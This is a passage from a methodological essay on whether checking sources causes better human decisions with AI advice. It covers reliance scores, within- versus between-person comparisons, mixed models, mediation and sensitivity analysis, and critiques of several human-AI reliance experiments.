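The weights on RSR and RAIR are the frequencies of the two kinds of disagreement. In one of the ten datasets, on fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI was right 87% of the time. The weight on RAIR is then more than six times the weight on RSR, so people who shifted towards their own answers would lose far more correct answers than they gained.

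The two kinds of disagreement were equally common in the invented example, so the gain in RSR and the loss in RAIR roughly cancelled. If behaviour stays the same and checking still has no effect, but the AI is right on 1,500 trials and wrong on 500, accuracy is 51% on checked trials and 61% on unchecked ones, so checking looks harmful. With the numbers reversed, accuracy is 61% on checked trials and 49% on unchecked ones, so checking looks helpful. An experimenter who chooses how often the AI is wrong can therefore change the apparent effect of checking on accuracy even if people's behaviour stays the same.

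### A warning and not a proof

A higher RSR with a lower RAIR is a reason to suspect reverse causation or confounding, but it doesn't prove either. It also doesn't show that checking is useless, because the same pattern appeared in the example where checking improved both scores.

Checking could also cause the shift. In the medical experiment described earlier, broken links made some participants think that the AI was making things up. A person who comes to think this after one check may start to reject the AI's right answers along with its wrong ones. The check would then raise RSR and lower RAIR.

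Changes to an AI's role can produce this pattern too. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that gives direct recommendations with one that plays devil's advocate. The devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, whether the AI performed well or badly. In the car-price experiment, adding the separate verdicts on photos and specifications moved people the other way. It raised agreement with right advice from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%. Mishra and colleagues assigned the display at random, so suspicion can't explain who saw it, and the shift was probably an effect of the display.

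An increase in both scores also doesn't prove that checking works. Suppose people pay attention on half of the trials. When attentive, they check 80% of the time and choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's 80% of the time. When inattentive, they check 20% of the time and choose correctly 50% of the time. As before, checking has no effect. RSR and RAIR are still both 74% on checked trials and 56% on unchecked ones, and $d'$ is also higher on checked trials. The attentive trials might come from careful people or from times when any given person is more attentive, and researchers need different comparisons to address each possibility.

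The diagnostic therefore works best as a check on claims based on a single score. If a paper reports that people who checked were better at resisting wrong advice, the reader should also look at how they responded to correct advice. If RAIR fell by about as much as RSR rose, suspicion could explain the whole result.

### Decision time in a simulated diagnosis task

*Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?* (Johnson, 2025) randomly raised the stakes of a task, which made people take longer over their decisions, and measured how often they followed an AI's mistakes. The analysis covers 52 people who judged from simulated X-rays whether invented creatures called Blockies were sick. A Blocky was sick if it had at least two of four symptoms, such as a strongly bent spine. People first diagnosed 40 images alone, which supplied their initial answers. They then diagnosed the same 40 in a different order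 with an AI's recommendation, which was wrong on 12. People had no outside sources to search, so the measure of checking effort is time.

Johnson told one group that the disease was life-threatening and offered them a bonus of up to £4.50 for accurate diagnoses. The other group was told that the disease was mild and offered up to £1.50. The high-stakes group took significantly longer once the AI's advice was available, though not in the first round. Johnson interprets the extra time as more effort to validate decisions, and had predicted that higher stakes would help people reject wrong advice.

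Instead, the high-stakes group rejected wrong advice significantly less often than the low-stakes group. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with right advice or in accuracy.

If people had spent the extra time on checks that exposed the AI's errors, they should have rejected more of its wrong advice. Johnson concludes that higher stakes and additional effort led people to rely more on wrong advice. But only the stakes were randomized, so the experiment can't show that the effort had this effect. People who fear a serious mistake may feel safer agreeing with the AI, however long they take.

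A correlation between time and reliance in the same task could give a very different impression. Suppose people usually followed the AI and were slow when they went against it, as Krajbich and colleagues' work would suggest. Long decisions would then go with a higher RSR and a lower RAIR, even if people didn't examine the X-rays more closely when they took longer. A researcher who looked only at RSR might conclude that the extra time protected people from AI errors.

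The experiment is only weak evidence that high stakes made people worse at resisting wrong advice. The groups had only 28 and 24 people, after Johnson excluded seven for finishing in under 20 minutes. The stakes may have influenced who rushed, so this exclusion could bias the comparison of decision times. Each person saw only 12 wrong recommendations, so a single decision changes someone's score by about 8 points. Both groups gave accuracy the same median importance, so the longer decision times are the main sign that the stakes felt different. Still, the group that took longer showed no sign of resisting the AI's wrong advice better.

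Johnson's measures are also not quite RSR and RAIR, because they count all 40 images regardless of what the person answered in the first round. RSR would leave out any of the 12 AI errors that the person had also made alone. A group could therefore reject wrong advice less often simply because its members had made more of those errors alone.

Computing RSR and RAIR from the two rounds would create its own problems. The initial answers come from a separate round, so people were not keeping or abandoning an answer they had just given. Someone guessing on a hard image would give a different answer half the time even if they ignored the AI, and the scores would count some of these changes as reliance.

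Johnson also set the stakes before the first round, so they could have affected which images people got right on their own, and therefore which trials counted toward RSR and RAIR in each group. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or time in that round, which is reassuring, but they could have been equally accurate while getting different images right. Assigning the stakes after each initial answer would have kept them from affecting which trials counted.

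## Comparing trials and comparing people

Checked and unchecked trials can differ because different people contribute them, or because the same people are in a different state of mind when they check. A researcher who pools all the trials can't tell which. To separate the two explanations, the researcher needs several trials from each person to compare both people with one another and each person's checked trials with their unchecked ones.

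### Two people who gain nothing from checking

Suppose A and B each complete 20 trials on which their initial answer is right and the AI is wrong. A checks 16 of them and keeps the right answer 75% of the time. B checks 4 and keeps the right answer 25% of the time. Each person's rate is the same on checked and unchecked trials.

| | RSR on checked trials | RSR on unchecked trials |
|---|---|---|
| Person A | 12/16 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
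| Person B | 1/4 = 25% | 4/16 = 25% |
| Both together | 13/20 = 65% | 7/20 = 35% |

Neither person gains anything from checking, but the pooled RSR is 30 points higher on checked trials because A supplies 16 of the 20 checked trials and would have done well on them without checking. A may know the subject better, or may distrust AI in general.

The *within-person association* measures whether a person does better on trials where they check more than their own average, and here it is zero. The *between-person association* measures whether people who check more on average also do better on average. It is strong here, since A checks 80% of the time and has an RSR of 75%, while B checks 20% of the time and has an RSR of 25%.

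Which association matters depends on the decision. A designer who wants to add a link to a source needs to know what the same person would do with the same answer after more checking. An employer hiring a reviewer may only need to know that habitual checkers make fewer mistakes, whatever the reason.

The two associations can have opposite signs. For example, intense exercise can trigger a heart attack in some people, but people who exercise regularly are less likely to have one. Neubauer, Koval and colleagues (2025) note in *Experiments in Daily Life* that even when researchers randomise a treatment from moment to moment, it is unclear whether its effects within people carry over to differences between people.

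### One model for both comparisons

A mixed logistic model can estimate both associations at once. Take only the trials that count toward RSR. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if person $i$ kept the right answer on question $j$ and 0 if not, let $E_{ij}$ be their checking effort on that question, and let $\bar E_i$ be their average effort. The model is

$$\log\frac{P(Y_{ij}=1)}{P(Y_{ij}=0)}=\beta_0+\beta_W\,(E_{ij}-\bar E_i)+\beta_B\,\bar E_i+u_i+v_j$$

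- $\beta_W$ is the within-person association. It is the change in the log-odds of keeping the right answer when a person puts in one unit more effort than their own average.
- $\beta_B$ is the between-person association. It compares two people whose average efforts differ by one unit, each on a trial where they check as much as they usually do.
- $u_i$ allows some people to keep right answers more often than others who check equally much, and $v_j$ does the same for questions. The model treats both as random draws from normal distributions centred on zero.
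- $\beta_0$ sets the overall level.

If effort is 1 for a checked trial and 0 for an unchecked one, the trials from A and B give a $\beta_W$ of 0 and a $\beta_B$ of about 3.7. (Two people are too few to fit the model properly, but the arithmetic is the same.) A regression of the pooled trials on effort alone gives 1.2, which matches neither. Adding $u_i$ without splitting effort into its two parts still gives a single effort coefficient that blends the two associations.

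Fitting the model separately to trials where the initial answer was wrong and the AI was right does the same for RAIR. If $\beta_W$ is positive for RSR and negative for RAIR, that is the same warning sign as in the raw scores.

The average $\bar E_i$ has to come from the same trials used to fit the model. If a researcher calculates it from all of a person's trials but fits the model only to those that count toward RSR, the deviations no longer average zero for each person. The estimate of $\beta_W$ then partly reflects differences between people.

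### What each comparison leaves in

Subtracting a person's average removes whatever stays the same about them, such as skill, general distrust of AI, or a habit of opening sources, but not suspicion that changes from one answer to the next. In the earlier example where checking had no effect, everyone followed the same rules, so the whole false gap of 23 points in RSR would remain after this adjustment.

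Comparing people's averages over many comparable questions largely removes the effect of momentary suspicion, because everyone sees some answers that look odd and some that don't. It doesn't remove differences in skill or general distrust, and either could explain why people who check more also do better.

Rohrer and Murayama (2023) show in *These are not the effects you are looking for* that within-person data are not sufficient for causal inference, because a confounder can vary over time within the same person. Such data are not necessary either, since an experiment that assigns different people to different treatments can reveal an average effect.

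Some momentary suspicion is common to everyone. For example, Venezuela may strike most people as an odd answer to the plant question, so most check it and most reject it. The term $v_j$ only partly accounts for this shared suspicion, for the same reason that $u_i$ alone doesn't separate the two associations. A researcher can remove more of it by also subtracting the average effort that everyone spent on that question with that AI answer. The remaining suspicion is specific to one person and one answer, as when someone is suspicious because they once read about Colombian orchids. Removing that would require measuring suspicion before the check, which has its own difficulties.

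### When earlier trials change later checking

People also learn about the AI as they use it. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes two feedback loops. Each piece of good advice raises trust and makes checking seem less necessary, while a failure lowers trust and makes people check more.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes their experiment more fully. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs. For a randomly chosen half of the students, the aid was wrong about the first fault. It was then right 5 or 20 times in a row, depending on the group, before giving everyone a wrong diagnosis at the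 end.

In the longer sessions, students who had seen the early failure inspected 97.4% of the readings needed to check the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. The difference lasted through all four half-hour blocks, even as trust slowly recovered. At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen the early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not.

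Because the researchers randomised the early failure, we can reasonably conclude that it increased checking and reduced errors. It's much less clear that the extra checking caused the reduction in errors. The figures on checking come only from the longer sessions, where 2 of 22 students with an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 3 of 22 without one. Nearly all of the difference in errors came from the shorter sessions, where 0 of 22 students with an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of 22 without one. The failure may also have made students read more attentively or accept the aid's advice less readily, regardless of how many readings they opened.

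Feedback can also mislead a within-person comparison. Imagine 100 people who each complete two trials in which their initial answer is right and the AI's is wrong, and suppose that checking has no effect. On the first trial nobody checks, and 50 people keep the right answer. Those 50 learn that the AI was wrong, so they check on the second trial, while the other 50 don't. Half of each group then keeps the right answer. Among the people who checked, the share who kept the right answer fell from 100% without checking to 50% with it, so checking looks harmful.

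Across the pooled trials, RSR is 50% with checking and 50% without, which correctly suggests no effect. But a within-person comparison can only include the 50 people who checked once. All of them were right on their unchecked trial, and half were right on their checked trial. Checking therefore seems to cut RSR from 100% to 50%, but only because people had to succeed on the first trial before they started checking.

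This bias shrinks as the number of trials per person grows. Controlling for the previous result doesn't fully remove it, since a person's average effort still includes checks that earlier results prompted. A researcher could instead compare people with the same history on their next trial, but that comparison brings back differences in skill and general distrust. Experimenters can reduce the problem by not telling people whether they were right, but someone who opens a source and finds the AI wrong still gets that feedback.

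### Scores that rest on two trials

Researchers who compare people may want to calculate RSR for each person and correlate it with average checking. Most experiments have too few AI errors for that. Suppose each person sees four AI errors, as in the medical experiment described earlier, and gets half of the questions right alone. Each person's RSR is then based on two trials on average. For one person in 16, RSR is undefined because all four initial answers were wrong. Another four in 16 have only one usable trial, so their RSR can only be 0% or 100%.

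Two usable trials are hardly better. Someone who keeps right answers 70% of the time in the long run has a 49% chance of scoring 100%, a 42% chance of scoring 50%, and a 9% chance of scoring 0%. If people's long-run rates vary around 70% with a standard deviation of 15 points, luck on two trials adds noise with a standard deviation of about 31 points. A true correlation of 0.50 between checking and RSR would then be measured as roughly 0.22.

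Leaving out people with undefined scores is also a problem, because they tend to know the least about the subject. The mixed model handles this better because it uses every eligible trial and doesn't require a score for each person. But it still gives more weight to people with more eligible trials. Someone who answers 80% of questions correctly on their own supplies four times as many trials for RSR as someone who answers 20% correctly, and a quarter as many for RAIR. The two scores therefore describe different mixtures of people, even within one experiment.

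### Browsing records from 199 people

Yazan and colleagues are unusual in reporting both associations. In their experiment, which included the plant question, each participant answered six questions and could open any website or AI tool.

Checking was mostly habit. Eighty-two people opened ordinary websites on all six questions, and 63 opened them on none. The other 54 opened them on some questions but not others, so only their results can show whether the same person does better with a website than without one. In the researchers' model of who opened a website, differences between people account for about 90% of the variation that the other predictors leave unexplained (a variance of 28.50, against a fixed 3.29 for individual trials), and differences between questions account for none.

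Whether the chatbot was right didn't predict checking either, in contrast to the step-by-step uncertainty display tested by Villavicencio and colleagues.

Habit doesn't rule out suspicion as a reason for checking, though. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 of the 199 participants described checking only under certain conditions, and most participants mentioned intuition, such as a sense that an answer sounded wrong. Some participants may have varied how many pages they opened, or used another AI tool.

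The researchers then split each kind of effort into a person's average and each trial's deviation from that average, and used both to predict whether the final answer was right. Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of a correct final answer for a one-standard-deviation increase in effort.

| Kind of effort | Between people | Within people |
|---|---|---|
| Other AI tools and AI summaries opened | 0.29 (p < .001) | 0.00 (p = .978) |
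| Ordinary websites opened | −0.00 (p = .969) | −0.03 (p = .683) |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 0.13 (p = .082) | 0.15 (p = .037) |

People who opened other AI tools more often were more accurate, and their odds of a right answer were about a third higher for each standard deviation increase in how often they did so. But they were no more accurate on the questions where they opened more AI tools than usual. Opening ordinary websites didn't predict accuracy in comparisons between people or between one person's questions.

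Yazan and colleagues conclude that merely consulting other sources reduces reliance, and they suggest other AI tools as an efficient way to check. The between-person association only weakly supports this advice, because people who routinely consult several AI tools may also be more diligent or better at phrasing questions. The model adjusts for trust and familiarity with AI terms, but not for diligence or skill at phrasing questions.

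The zero within-person association doesn't show that other AI tools are useless, either. Someone who opens four instead of their usual two may do so because the first two disagreed. People would then be putting extra effort into the hardest questions, which could hide a real benefit. About 59% of participants never opened another AI tool, so they provide no within-person comparison.

The split results also combine trials where the chatbot was right with trials where it was wrong, which can hide opposite effects. In the same experiment, general trust in chatbots was associated with higher accuracy when the chatbot was right (coefficient 0.54) and lower accuracy when it was wrong (−0.37), but the coefficient in the combined data was only 0.06. Any opposite effects of websites on accepting right and wrong advice could cancel in the same way.

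The researchers do report separate models for right and wrong chatbot answers, but these models don't split effort into its two parts. Opening other AI tools predicted accuracy when the chatbot was right (0.53, p = .019), but there was no detectable association when it was wrong (0.11, p = .329). If other AI tools mainly exposed the chatbot's errors, we would expect a stronger association when the chatbot was wrong. However, the estimates are imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance.

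This experiment also lacks the data needed to calculate RSR or RAIR, because participants gave no initial answers. The researchers randomised whether the chatbot was correct and whether its style was warm or neutral, but participants chose what to open, so the associations in the table all come from those choices.

### Medical students and drug references

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) makes a stronger causal claim from an experiment with a similar weakness. In the experiment, 120 medical students prescribed from a list of medicines for each of six invented patients. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient. The prescribing software gave correct alerts, incorrect alerts, or none. When an alert was incorrect, the software flagged a safe medicine and did not flag the dangerous one. Students could open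 a drug reference to check any medicine.

When alerts were incorrect, students were more likely to prescribe the dangerous medicine, or withhold the safe one, if they had not opened the reference for that medicine. The paper says it is "very likely that this relationship is causal".

Each student saw each combination of alert type and list length only once, so the comparison within any one combination is between students who opened the reference and students who didn't. This comparison doesn't control for stable differences in knowledge and care, or for suspicion about the particular medicine. A student who vaguely remembers that a drug is risky for patients with kidney disease has reason both to look it up and not to prescribe it.

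The causal reading has some support. The reference had the information needed to spot the error, and a student who had never learned of the danger was unlikely to find it elsewhere in the task. Students who already knew of it could skip the reference and still answer correctly, which would make checking look less useful than it was. The same association appeared without any alerts, though only for the longer lists. That would fit if looking things up prevents errors, but also if careful students both look more things up and make fewer errors for other reasons.

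The authors also modelled the share of task time that students spent on references. Students who prescribed the dangerous medicine spent 24.7% of their time on references, against 28.4% for those who did not. Time is the outcome and the error is a predictor, so the model estimates how much students who made errors had read, not how many errors more reading would have prevented. The model includes a term like $u_i$ for differences between students, but does not separate a student's usual error rate from errors in a particular scenario. Since every student completed six scenarios, the authors could have made a split like the one by Yazan and colleagues, though with very few trials per student.

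The researchers did control the alerts, balancing which patients came with which alerts and randomising the order. Fewer students opened the reference for the dangerous medicine when alerts were incorrect than when there were none, so it is fair to say that the incorrect alerts reduced this kind of checking. According to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, the original analysis of the experiment found that incorrect alerts raised errors by 86.6% compared with no alerts. But an alert can also mislead a student directly, so we can't attribute all of this increase to the missing checks.

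### Looking at the evidence and missing it

When the software wrongly flagged a safe medicine, 45.9% of the medical students who opened the right reference still withheld the medicine.

Manzey and colleagues found something similar in an earlier experiment with the life-support simulator. They randomly assigned 56 students to work with one of three versions of the aid or without one. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then misdiagnosed the next. Of the 42 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 without one identified the fault correctly. Because the researchers assigned the aids at random, the wrong diagnosis almost certainly caused many of those errors.

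Opening more of the necessary readings did not reliably protect students from following the aid when it was wrong. Of the 18 who followed it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see the error, and the share of necessary readings opened did not differ significantly between students who followed the aid and those who didn't. This was true even though suspicion should matter less in this setting, since the experimenters had told everyone to check and nearly everyone did.

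Only the students who caught the error slowed down when the diagnosis was wrong, and they spent longer on each reading than those who missed it. The two groups had spent about the same time per reading while the aid was right, so the difference wasn't due to a stable habit of reading slowly.

A within-person analysis would find that students did better when they took longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues attribute the extra time to students noticing that the readings did not fit the diagnosis and then studying them for longer. That would be reverse causation within a single check. Slower reading may also have led some students to notice the mismatch, and the recorded times can't show which came first.

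The later experiment, with 88 students, examined why some people look at contradicting evidence and still follow the aid. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students followed the aid, and five of them had opened all the readings they needed. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was much lower. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

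The researchers call it "looking-but-not-seeing" when people keep clicking through the usual checks but stop paying attention to the results. Five people is a small number. The students also answered the questions after making the decision, so some may have remembered a reading that fitted the choice they had just made. Asking before the decision would avoid that, but it would also prompt people to pay attention, which would change the behaviour the researchers wanted to measure.

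## Mediation analysis and adjustment for suspicion

Comparing people with themselves can't control for a person's suspicion of a particular answer, so researchers can measure that suspicion and compare checked and unchecked trials on which people were equally suspicious. Suspicion is also the main threat to mediation analysis, which researchers use to argue that an interface improves decisions by making people check more.

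### Rating suspicion before the check

The suspicion rating has to come after the AI's answer appears, because until then there is nothing to doubt. It also has to come before the person opens any source, because checking can change how much they doubt the answer. One option is to ask the person how likely the AI's answer is to be wrong, from 0 to 100%. On a true-or-false question where the person and the AI disagree, this is also the chance that the person's own answer is right. On questions with more options, both can be wrong, so the researcher should ask about each answer separately.

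In the zero-effect example, adjusting for a perfect rating of suspicion removes the whole false gap in RSR. When suspicion is high, people keep their right answer on 336 of 480 checked trials and 84 of 120 unchecked trials, which is 70% in both. When suspicion is low, they keep it on 24 of 80 checked trials and 96 of 320 unchecked trials, which is 30% in both.

Now suppose the rating is right on only 80% of trials. Of the 480 checked trials with high suspicion, people rate 384 as high and 96 as low. Of the 80 checked trials with low suspicion, they rate 64 as low and 16 as high. Repeating this for the unchecked trials gives four groups.

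| Rated suspicion | Checked trials | RSR | Unchecked trials | RSR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 400 (384 truly high) | 68% | 160 (96 truly high) | 54% | +14 points |
| Low | 160 (96 truly high) | 54% | 280 (24 truly high) | 33% | +21 points |

The gap averages about 17 points across the 560 trials with a high rating and the 440 with a low one, down from 23 before the adjustment. The adjustment narrows the gap so little because the decision to check is a sign of suspicion. Among trials with a low rating, suspicion was actually high on 60% of those that people checked and 9% of those that they didn't.

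More accurate ratings reduce the false gap, but slowly. A rating that is right on 90% of trials leaves a gap of 11 points, and one that is right on 95% leaves 6. The false gap in RAIR is just as persistent, since the 80% rating only reduces it from 21 points to about 15. If an association between checking and RSR shrinks after adjustment but doesn't vanish, the remainder may still reflect suspicion that the rating missed.

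A second measure of doubt can recover some of what the rating misses. The time a person takes over the initial answer is one such measure, and it takes no extra effort to collect. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that each doubling of the time spent on a first decision was associated with 26% more time on the second, perhaps because people who were unsure needed longer for both. The advice and the check can't have affected the time spent on the first decision, although that time reflects doubt about the person's own answer more than doubt about the AI's.

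General trust questionnaires are a poor substitute for trust ratings of each answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied less on an AI system used the underlying evidence more, and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." But their questionnaire answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI.

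The rating may also not predict checking at all. Pyae suggests that looking something up takes a chatbot user so little effort that checking may become routine and lose its connection with trust. If so, suspicion can't explain the association between checking and good decisions. But a very noisy rating would also fail to predict checking. The researcher can tell these cases apart by testing whether the rating predicts the user's final decision. If it predicts neither, the rating is probably mostly noise.

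### Asking for a provisional answer

Two people can both think there's a 60% chance that the AI is wrong even if only one of them has made up their mind. To detect reverse causation, researchers could therefore also ask people, before they check, which answer they would submit if they had to stop now.

In the plant example, the person who opens the page only for reassurance would say Colombia. The person who would have switched without the page would say Venezuela, then read the page and submit Colombia. In the zero-effect example, the provisional and final answers would be the same on every trial, so the researcher would see that checking had changed nothing.

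People sometimes change their minds just by thinking longer, so the researcher still needs to know how often answers change without a check. Stating a provisional answer could also make people reluctant to abandon it, which would hide some of the benefit of checking.

### Whether the question creates suspicion

Asking people how likely the AI is to be wrong may make them suspect that it is. They may then check answers they would otherwise have accepted. The adjusted comparison could still be sound, but it would describe people whom the researcher had prompted to doubt the AI. Someone who has just put the chance of error at 80% may also feel bound to reject the advice.

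The researcher can test for this by giving the question to a random half of the participants and comparing the two halves' checking rates, RAIR and RSR. It's better to randomise by person than by trial, because someone who has answered the question a few times may keep considering it on trials that leave it out. Neutral wording, such as "How likely is each answer to be right?", should also help because it doesn't single out the AI.

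If the two halves behave alike, the rating probably had little effect on behavior, though a small experiment could easily miss a difference of a few points. If they differ, the researcher can report separate, unadjusted results for the people who never saw the question.

### Checks that can't reveal the answer

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the supposed cause can't have the supposed effect, so any association must come from something else. In studies of checking, the natural choice is a check that reveals nothing, such as opening a page with no useful information. If people who open that page are also better at keeping right answers, the page can't have caused the difference.

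Suppose the experimenter makes sources fail to load on a random share of clicks. The experimenter can then measure how people who chose to check do without the evidence, which is normally missing from the data. In the earlier example, where a check reveals the right answer 30% of the time, RSR would be 75% after clicks that worked, 64% after clicks that failed, and 41% when people didn't click. The 23-point difference between failed clicks and no clicks reflects suspicion, and the 11-point difference between working and failed clicks is the effect of seeing the page.

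This works only if people infer nothing about the AI from the failure. Broken links made some people in the medical experiment doubt the AI, so the error message should give the connection as the cause, and the researcher should record whether people look elsewhere.

Some participants in the plant experiment created a rough version of this control themselves. Yazan and colleagues report that some people checked the chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot. A chatbot that has made a mistake may well repeat it, so asking again should reveal less than consulting an independent source. Yet messages to the chatbot were the only kind of effort with a detectable within-person association with accuracy.

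Perhaps people sent more messages when they were more engaged with the question, and the engagement made them more accurate. But a follow-up message can also get a chatbot to correct itself or explain a right answer better. Sending messages was only one of three kinds of effort, and the p-value was not far below .05, so the result could easily be due to chance.

### What a mediation analysis assumes

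Suppose an experimenter adds a warning to some of the AI's answers, and people who see the warning check more often and are better at resisting wrong advice. One possible explanation is that the warning helped by making people check. In this explanation, checking is the *mediator*, the variable through which the treatment produces its effect.

The usual analysis, which Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986, fits two regressions:

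$$M_i=\alpha_M+a\,T_i+e_{Mi}\qquad\qquad Y_i=\alpha_Y+c\,T_i+b\,M_i+e_{Yi}$$

On trial $i$, $T_i$ is 1 if the person sees the warning, $M_i$ is 1 if they check, and $Y_i$ is 1 if they keep their right answer. Path $a$ is the increase in checking due to the warning. Path $b$ is the difference in RSR between checked and unchecked trials with the same version of the interface. The product $a\times b$ is supposed to be the warning's effect through checking, and $c$ is the rest of the warning's effect.

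Random assignment of the warning keeps confounding out of path $a$, because people who see the warning are otherwise like those who don't. Suspicion still confounds path $b$, because people choose whether to check, and $b$ compares checked with unchecked trials, as the other analyses do.

Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out when the product has a causal meaning. Write $M_i(1)$ for the checking a person would do with the warning and $M_i(0)$ for the checking they would do without it. Write $Y_i(t,m)$ for their result with warning status $t$ and checking $m$. The effect through checking is

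$$\delta_i(t)=Y_i\big(t,M_i(1)\big)-Y_i\big(t,M_i(0)\big)$$

With $t=1$, the person sees the warning in both terms. In one they check as much as the warning makes them, and in the other they check only as much as they would have without it. Nobody ever observes the second situation, so the analysis needs an assumption to fill it in. Imai and colleagues use *sequential ignorability*, which has two parts:

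$$\{Y_i(t',m),\,M_i(t)\}\perp T_i\mid X_i$$

$$Y_i(t',m)\perp M_i(t)\mid T_i=t,\;X_i$$

The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", $X_i$ is whatever the researcher measured before the treatment, and $t$ and $t'$ can each be 0 or 1. The first line holds if the researcher randomly assigns who sees the warning. The second requires that, among people with the same interface version and the same $X_i$, checking is as good as random. Suspicion violates this requirement if it influences both checking and the decision.

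Under sequential ignorability and the linear model above, $a\times b$ equals the average effect through checking, but we can't tell from the data whether sequential ignorability holds. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013), in *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms*, also showed that without the second requirement, when the mediator and the outcome are both yes-or-no, the range of possible values for the average effect through the mediator always includes zero. An experiment that randomises only the warning therefore can't show whether its effect through checking is positive or negative, however many people take part.

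Randomising the mediator helps, but Bullock, Green and Ha (2010) warn in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* that even experiments can't overcome certain problems that arise mainly in mediation analysis. One difficulty, which Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto also describe, is that the warning's effect on checking and checking's effect on decisions may both vary from person to person. If a researcher shows in one experiment that the warning increases checking and in another that checking improves decisions, joining the two results could therefore be misleading.

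Multiplying the two average effects can give the wrong sign, as in this invented example. For half of the people, the warning raises checking by 40 percentage points, but checking lowers their success rate by 10 points because they land on misleading pages. The other half already check as much as they want to, so the warning doesn't affect them, and checking raises their success rate by 50 points. On average, the warning raises checking by 20 points and checking raises success by 20 points, which multiply to a gain of 4 points. The actual average effect through checking is a loss of 2 points, because the warning increases checking only among the people it harms.

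### A warning that works only through suspicion

Without a warning, suspicion is high on 60% of the 1,000 trials on which the initial answer is right and the AI is wrong. Suppose the warning raises this to 80% but doesn't change how people behave at each level of suspicion. They still check on 80% of high-suspicion trials and 20% of low-suspicion ones. Whether or not they check, they keep their answer on 70% of high-suspicion trials and 30% of low-suspicion ones.

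| | No warning | Warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High suspicion | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Trials checked | 56% | 68% | +12 points |
| RSR, all trials | 54% | 62% | +8 points |
| RSR, checked trials | 64% | 68% | |
| RSR, unchecked trials | 41% | 50% | |

Checking rises by 12 points, so $a$ is 0.12. The gap in RSR between checked and unchecked trials is 23 points without the warning and 18 points with it. With equal numbers of trials in both versions, the regression averages these to about 21 points, so $b$ is 0.207. The product is 0.025, or 2.5 points out of a total gain of 8. The researcher would report that checking accounts for about 31% of the warning's benefit.

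The true share is zero, because the warning would have raised RSR by the same 8 points if the experimenter had blocked every source. A designer who believed the analysis might spend money on better links when the warning's wording had caused the entire increase.

The same warning could harm decisions when the AI is right. If it raised the rate of high suspicion on those trials from 30% to 50%, checking would again rise by 12 points and RAIR would fall by 8. The same regression would attribute about a third of the loss to checking. The researcher would conclude that checking helps people resist wrong advice and stops them from accepting right advice, although checking has neither effect.

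Real interfaces often change suspicion and checking together. The uncertainty display in the medical experiment gave people a reason to doubt particular answers and also changed how often they searched. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A confident prediction presumably also lowers suspicion, so a change in decisions could come from the reduced effort or the reduced suspicion.

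### Why this is the hardest case

If suspicion were fixed before the experiment, the researcher could measure it in advance and include it in $X_i$. But any suspicion that the warning creates can only be measured afterwards. Suspicion measured then is partly a result of the treatment, so the researcher can't adjust for it under sequential ignorability.

Adjusting for suspicion can still work. In the warning example, a perfect rating of suspicion would bring $b$ down to zero, so the product would correctly be zero. The researcher would have to include suspicion in the regression for the decision but not in the one for checking. Including it in both would remove from $a$ the increase in checking that the extra suspicion caused, and that increase is part of the effect through checking.

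But the example is easy because checking has the same effect, none, on everyone. If checking instead helped only suspicious people, because they read with a particular flaw in mind, the effect through checking would depend on how suspicious each person would be with the warning and how much they would check without it. No one can do the same trial both with and without the warning, so we can't learn how these two quantities are related, even from perfect ratings.

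Imai, Keele and Yamamoto explain that a researcher can avoid this problem by making a further assumption, for example that the treatment and the mediator do not interact. The warning's direct effect on each person would then have to be the same whether or not they check. That seems unlikely if a warning also makes people read more carefully.

### How large a confounder would have to be

Since the data can't show whether suspicion biases $b$, a researcher can use a *sensitivity analysis* to find how strong the bias would have to be to remove the result. Imai and colleagues base theirs on the correlation $\rho$ between the two error terms, $e_{Mi}$ and $e_{Yi}$. Sequential ignorability implies that $\rho$ is zero. If an unmeasured confounder makes people both check more and keep their answer more often, $\rho$ is positive.

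For any assumed value of $\rho$, the effect through the mediator is

$$\delta=\frac{a\,\sigma_1}{\sigma_2}\left\{\tilde\rho-\rho\sqrt{\frac{1-\tilde\rho^{\,2}}{1-\rho^{2}}}\right\}$$

Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the decision and of checking after accounting for the warning alone, and $\tilde\rho$ is the correlation between the two residuals. All three are estimated from the data. The effect is zero exactly when $\rho$ equals $\tilde\rho$.

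In the warning example, $\tilde\rho$ is about 0.20. The formula gives:

| Assumed $\rho$ | Effect of the warning on RSR through checking |
|---|---|
| 0 | +2.5 points |
| 0.1 | +1.3 points |
| 0.2 | 0.0 points |
| 0.3 | −1.3 points |

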